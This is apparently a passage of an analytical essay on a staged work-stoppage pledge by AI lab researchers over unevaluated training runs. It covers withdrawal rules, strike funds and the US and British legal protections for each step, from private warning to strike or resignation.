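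People who join on the sixth day know that they may have to stop work on the tenth. They are probably more serious than those who signed a year earlier, when a stoppage seemed remote. Somebody still has to confirm that they work for the company and that management did not send them.

Ten days is also long enough for signatories to see an employment lawyer, and for those on visas to find out how an unpaid month would affect their status. Some who get bad news will withdraw, but it is better to learn that before the stoppage than during it. Ten days is far too short to build up savings, since a researcher who puts aside a fifth of each month's pay needs five months to save one month's pay.

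Publishing a rising count of signatories can strengthen everyone's resolve, because each new signatory brings the total closer to the number the next hesitant person needs to see before committing. A falling count can weaken that resolve, and when the organisers decide whether to publish the count, they don't yet know whether it will rise or fall.

### Remedies

Keeping the names secret makes it much harder for the company to target signatories with offers. If 150 of its 1,000 researchers have signed and it makes offers at random, it has to approach about 340 researchers to reach 51 signatories. The organisers can still publish the number of signatories, but not every day, because if the count drops by one the morning after a manager speaks to a particular researcher, the manager can guess who left. Secrecy doesn't protect known organisers or people the company merely suspects of signing.

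A ban on withdrawals during a review could not be enforced, and some signatories would stay on the list but keep working when the others stopped. A group that expects 150 people to stop work and finds that only 80 have is worse off than one that knew about the withdrawals in advance. A ban would also discourage people from signing. A better rule allows withdrawals only on the last day, after the panel has sent its finding. Signatories would then decide with the best information available and without first seeing others leave. This also makes it harder for the company to win people over one at a time, although managers could still ask them to promise privately to withdraw on the last day.

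A confirming vote on the last day would serve a similar purpose to a statutory strike vote, showing how many people are really willing to stop. At least two-thirds of the 150 would have to confirm. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of confirming, the group would fall short about one time in six. At 75 per cent, it would fall short less than one time in a hundred. The vote should be secret, and the organisers should announce only the final total, so that early votes can't influence later ones. Because silence again counts against acting, the vote suits a joint resignation better than a one-month stoppage.

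A strike fund helps signatories who would otherwise drop out because they can't afford a month without pay. If a month's pay averages $20,000, covering all 150 signatories would cost $3 million. Covering only the 30 most vulnerable would cost $600,000, or $4,000 from each signatory, and would do more per dollar if they are the people most likely to set off further departures. The signatories would have to build the fund before any dispute. It could not replace unvested stock worth millions, so it would do little to counter a large retention award.

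A shared channel where signatories report every offer or private assurance from the company is most useful for factual claims. If a manager tells five people that the evaluation took place, the panel can check whether it did. The evidence is mixed on whether the channel helps with offers of money or promotion. Publicity could make a generous offer more damaging by convincing other signatories that their colleagues will accept. In Landeo and Spier's experiment, talking helped most when the seller had to treat everyone alike. Signatories can't impose that rule on their employer, but they can agree to refuse any special benefit until the review ends. The panel could then publish the terms of an offer without naming who received it. The agreement should cover only new offers, so that nobody has to refuse a long-awaited promotion that happens to arrive during the review.

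The invented pledge could add these clauses:

14. Signatories may withdraw only in the last 24 hours of the review, and the panel must send its finding before then. The independent person may allow an earlier withdrawal for urgent personal reasons. Anyone who withdraws may rejoin before the review ends.
15. The independent person keeps the names secret and publishes the number of signatories when the panel sends its demand and when the review ends. New signatories may join until the panel sends its finding.
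16. Signatories whom the company dismisses or suspends during a review still count towards the 100, unless they withdraw.
17. Signatories report any offer or private assurance about the dispute to the panel. Until the review ends, they accept no new benefit that the company has not offered to all staff in similar jobs.

Clause 16 reduces what a company can gain from dismissals. Suppose it dismisses 50 signatories on the second day. Under the original clauses, one withdrawal would then cancel the stoppage, but under Clause 16 it would still take 51. Counting the dismissed is reasonable because the company has lost their work too, but it weakens the assurance that persuaded people to sign. In the worst case, only 50 current employees would stop work, half as many as each signatory was counting on.

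## Checking the legal risk of each step

Signatories' legal protection against dismissal depends partly on which step they have reached. US and British law protect people who ask questions together better than people who stop work, and both treat people harshly if they refuse part of their job while doing the rest. The early steps of a staged pledge are therefore fairly safe, but the employer has had time to prepare before the riskier ones.

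### Who has protection in the United States

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". *The Right to Strike*, guidance from the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel, explains that they don't need a union to do so. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), workers walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, and the Supreme Court held that their employer could not fire them for it. The Court added that they did not have to make a demand first, and that it didn't matter whether walking out was wise. US law therefore doesn't require the early steps of a staged pledge, and signatories don't lose their protection just because an alarm turns out to be false.

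The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct others, among other powers. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managers who shape company policy. A research lead who assigns work to five colleagues may count as a supervisor whatever their job title, in which case the company could probably dismiss them for signing. The three panel members are the most visible signatories, so they should not be team leads.

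Employees must also act in their own interests as employees. *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) extended section 7 to causes beyond the immediate workplace, but the Court warned that a cause's connection to employees' interests can become too weak. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the Board denied protection to nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted for the residents, not themselves. Most safety pledges also exist mainly to protect other people.

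The Microsoft case depended on this connection. The invitation to the Gaza protest linked to a months-old petition with one demand about employees' safety. The Board's lawyers considered this too indirect, according to Labor Relations Update. They also rejected the argument that Microsoft's contracts with Israel could hurt its finances and therefore staff pay. In their memo, which is not a Board ruling, the lawyers applied *Home Depot* (2024), under which one genuine workplace aim is enough for protection even if other aims matter more. The general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the Board to overturn that decision. If she succeeds, a pledge mainly about catastrophe could lose protection even if it includes a real workplace demand.

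Astral Codex Ten argues that many safety issues are also workplace issues, including audits, the staffing of safety teams and AI systems that could automate researchers' own jobs. It concedes that the danger of AI destroying the world probably doesn't count, because a general disaster would qualify only if it harmed working conditions more than everything else. In the invented pledge, signatories could demand that nobody has to work on an unevaluated run and that the company does not punish anyone who reports one. Every letter should include these demands. Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Advice Memo Clears Employer In Political Protest Firings* (2026) advises employers to record the purpose of a protest at the time it happens.

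### The warning and the written demand

A letter from the panel is clearly joint activity, while one employee's private complaint may not be. The signatories also keep working, so the company can't punish them for being absent. CalChamber's *Legality of Intermittent or Partial Strike* describes a case in which Ohio Bell employees wore street clothes to work as a protest. The Board held that the company broke the law by giving them documented warnings.

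Going public adds a legal risk. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court let a television company dismiss technicians whose leaflets attacked its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. A private letter that states its workplace demands avoids this problem. But if the letter threatens a stoppage that the law does not protect, the company could argue that the threat is unprotected too.

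### Whistleblower law and warnings of catastrophe

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that AI employees often fear risks that are not yet illegal. A federal bill to protect such warnings was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would also cover contractors and former employees.

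California's SB 53 already protects some employees who warn of a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a warning about a lawful Pentagon contract would fall outside this protection.

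Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents can use this protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this group could include a large share of a laboratory's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. SB 53 does not protect contractors.

However, all employees are protected when they report violations of the law, including SB 53 itself. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If the invented company's framework promised outside evaluations, starting a run without one could be a violation, and any employee could report it without showing that 50 people might die. A promise made only in an interview would be much harder for employees to rely on. Drafters in California should therefore base the red line on the published framework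 where they can.

Whether a disclosure is covered also depends on who receives it. According to the text on FindLaw, the catastrophic-risk provision covers disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A letter to a senior executive could qualify, but a signatory's first report to the panel probably would not unless a panel member has such authority. A message to a journalist probably would not qualify either.

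Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees who report in good faith. These employees are protected against retaliation only if they also have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. LawAI notes that somebody could use the channel properly and still have no retaliation claim if the company identified them. A signatory who has only glimpsed a large job could be in that position. The company only has to send monthly updates, so the first might arrive after a ten-day review had ended.

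An employee who sues has to show that their disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can grant temporary relief, and in deciding whether to do so it must consider whether the dismissal would frighten colleagues. The state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, so the threat of a lawsuit probably deters companies more than the fine does. These rules do not give employees a right to stop work.

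### Sharing evidence during the review

OpenAI's dismissals in October show how a review can get signatories into trouble. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI dismissed them a week later. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, wrote in a post quoted by the Associated Press that talking to METR, the evaluation organisation at issue, was his job.

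A panel that contacts the company's evaluator could face the same accusation. The panel would be safer asking the company to let the evaluator confirm the dates, and treating a refusal as an unanswered question. Written permission agreed in advance is better still. Anthropic has told staff they should share information with METR, except in categories such as model architecture. That rule would let an employee discuss whether an evaluation took place without guessing what the company considers secret.

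### Refusing part of the work

Clause 10 of the invented pledge has signatories stop working on the disputed run while continuing their other work. US law gives this refusal less protection than a strike, although it looks milder. The National Labor Relations Board has long held that employees cannot choose which duties to perform while drawing their normal pay. Staff who come to work but refuse to do any work are also at risk, because the law does not protect sit-down strikes.

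Repeated short strikes can also lose legal protection. In *Briggs & Stratton* (1949), the Supreme Court denied protection to workers who had stopped work 27 times in five months. OnLabor, a labour law blog, quotes the National Labor Relations Board's (NLRB) later reasoning that repeated stoppages covering only part of the day let strikers avoid the "risk of replacement and loss of pay". JD Supra's *The NLRB Confirms that Intermittent Strikes in Furtherance of the Same Goal* adds that a brief strike may end before the employer can arrange cover, leaving the employer exposed to the next one. In 2016, the NLRB General Counsel proposed protecting repeated strikes if they were complete stoppages, were not too brief or frequent, and the employer knew their purpose. The Board instead widened the category of unprotected strikes in a 2019 case involving Walmart.

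A pledge that schedules a partial refusal and then a full stoppage gives the employer written evidence of a plan. The Board has often wanted more than two stoppages before finding a pattern, but signatories would be safer stopping all work once. A US drafter could replace clause 10 with a request for reassignment that signatories would not enforce by refusing work, though this would weaken their response during the review.

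### The full stoppage and replacement

Employees who strike for better pay or conditions are economic strikers. Their employer cannot fire them for striking, but under *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) it can permanently replace them. Sachs, a labour law professor, calls this a famous contradiction in US law. According to the NLRB, replaced strikers go on a preferential hiring list, but this does little to help a researcher whose project has moved on.

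Notice makes replacement easier because in ten days a company can transfer engineers from other teams, contact contractors and hand some tasks to AI systems. An article on OnLabor argues that automating economic strikers' jobs can be unlawful, but the courts have not settled the question. In 2016, according to the National Law Review, the Board ruled against an employer that had hired permanent replacements to "teach the strikers and the Union a lesson", but few employers are likely to state that motive so openly.

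The review can also improve the strikers' legal position. If the company illegally punishes panel members for writing the letter, and the stoppage is partly a protest against that, the signatories become unfair-labour-practice strikers. The company then cannot permanently replace them and must take them back when the strike ends. This depends on the letter being legally protected.

Striking to enforce a red line about customers carries a separate legal risk, because Section 8(b)(4) forbids labour organisations to strike to make one employer stop doing business with another. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982), the Supreme Court applied this ban to dockworkers who refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan, even though their motive was political. A lawyer should check whether the signatories would count as a labour organisation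 and whether the ban would cover a strike against a Pentagon contract.

### British law from warning to strike

Britain protects the warning more broadly. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who tell their employer about a danger to anyone's health or safety, if they reasonably believe that the information shows the danger exists or is likely and that telling the employer is in the public interest. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths, although a small chance of catastrophe may not count as "likely". It also overrides contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure. This is relevant to Google DeepMind, where Steinhorn reports that researchers' contracts include a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. The company is reportedly looking to amend the clause after a former researcher, Sofia Liguori, made it public.

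A strike legally requires a trade dispute. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines this as a dispute between workers and their own employer that is wholly or mainly about listed subjects, including terms and conditions, the duties of employment, the allocation of work and discipline. A protest against Google's military policy would probably fail this test. A dispute over a contract signed by Google's American parent company might also fail if a separate British company employs the staff.

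A dispute about what staff must do can count as a trade dispute. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to block the broadcast of a football final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal found no trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that there might have been one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. The House of Lords later warned in *Universe Tankships* (1982) that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a new term. In *P v NASUWT* (2003), however, the House of Lords accepted that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil had a trade dispute, because they were contesting what their job required. A demand by staff not to work on unevaluated runs is closer to the teachers' case than a demand that the company stop those runs would be.

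Even with a trade dispute, a union must win a ballot before it calls a strike or a partial refusal, or the employer can sue it. A pledge that makes full action the default does not remove this requirement. The two statutory notices alone take 17 days in total, which is longer than the review period in the invented example. A ballot held before any crossing might not help, because the dispute must already exist or be imminent. A British pledge therefore needs either a longer review period or a current dispute about the right to refuse unevaluated work, which could support an early ballot.

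Employees who join a properly called strike have strong protection against dismissal for taking part, but those who stop work on their own initiative usually have little. Refusing only part of the work can also cost an employee all their pay. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council officer refused only to answer councillors' enquiries, and the Court of Appeal held that the council owed him nothing because it had told him it would not accept part of his work.

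### What DeepMind has to bargain over

In May, DeepMind's management said the unions had asked to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

Steinhorn reports the company's later argument that bargaining would exclude contracts and technologies. This is largely right about what the law would force the company to discuss. If the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the parties agree on more. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also says that UK law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. But the list of subjects staff may lawfully strike over is wider, and a union can hold a strike ballot without recognition. Even if the company refused to bargain over a right to decline military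 projects, its staff might still have a lawful dispute about their duties.

### Scarcity as protection

Scott Alexander responds to much of this by arguing that scarcity protects researchers better than any statute, because a company could not easily replace many of them at once. The DeepMind case partly supports him. Steinhorn reports that management worries about losing staff and has laid no one off in years, and publicity alone seems to have put the lifelong contract clause in question.

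The argument is strongest for a dozen star employees, but the invented pledge needs 100 people. If 30 of the 150 signatories are almost irreplaceable, at least 70 of those who stop work must be easier to replace. The company could dismiss some of them and negotiate with the stars. OpenAI's October dismissals show that it will let three specialists go at once, though Alexander has dozens in mind. In Britain, junior staff also generally need two years' service before they can claim ordinary unfair dismissal, which falls to six months in January 2027.

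The legal details matter more for people on visas. Under US immigration rules, H-1B workers do not lose their status merely by joining a strike, but if they are fired, they have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A British employer must normally stop sponsoring a worker who is absent without pay for more than four weeks in a year, unless the absence is for lawfully organised industrial action. A one-month stoppage without a valid ballot could therefore end a signatory's right to stay in Britain.

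Unvested shares give the company another hold over valuable staff, since a dismissed employee normally forfeits them. Vested shares may also be at risk. Sayidali and colleagues recount that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after press coverage, but Kokotajlo had to accept the risk before he knew it would. The outcome supports Alexander's view that publicity can succeed where the law offers little help.

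### Pledging to resign

Strikers remain employees and may have a right to return, which people who resign give up, usually along with their unvested shares. Most employers in the United States can also dismiss an employee as soon as they learn that the person plans to leave, unless they do so for an illegal reason. Signatories could argue that a joint threat to resign over working conditions is protected activity, but they would be risking their jobs on an uncertain argument.

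In Britain, a promise to resign if something happens is not notice of resignation. An employer that dismisses an employee before they give notice must normally pay them for the notice period, and some employees could claim unfair dismissal. Once an employee gives notice, though, the company can often send them home on full pay and cut off their access to the evidence.

A staged resignation pledge therefore lets the company choose who leaves first, perhaps just before their shares vest. Signatories can reduce this risk by promising unspecified "joint action" in the early letters, though this weakens the threat. Astral Codex Ten points out that threatening to quit can sometimes get employees what they want, and recommends consulting Psst, a nonprofit that offers tech workers legal advice, before making the threat.

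The table below is general information, not legal advice. It assumes that the signatories are not supervisors or managers.

| Step | Likely protection in the United States | Likely protection in Britain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Good if joint and tied to working conditions; SB 53 may also apply in California | Good if signatories reasonably believe there is a danger or a legal breach | Dismissal if the concern is only about outsiders, or too weakly supported |
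| Written demand | Similar to the warning | Similar if it discloses a danger or breach; weaker for questions alone | The company identifies the organisers |
| Sharing evidence outside the company | Weak without permission, except for reports to the authorities | Depends on the recipient and the evidence | Dismissal for breach of confidence |
| Refusing only the disputed work | Weak | Weak without a trade dispute and ballot | Dismissal, or loss of all pay in Britain |
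| Full stoppage | Protection against firing if tied to working conditions, but not against replacement | Strong after a valid ballot; otherwise weak | Permanent replacement in the United States; an invalid strike in Britain |
| Announcing a joint resignation | Uncertain | Notice pay, and sometimes an unfair-dismissal claim | Early dismissal and loss of unvested shares |
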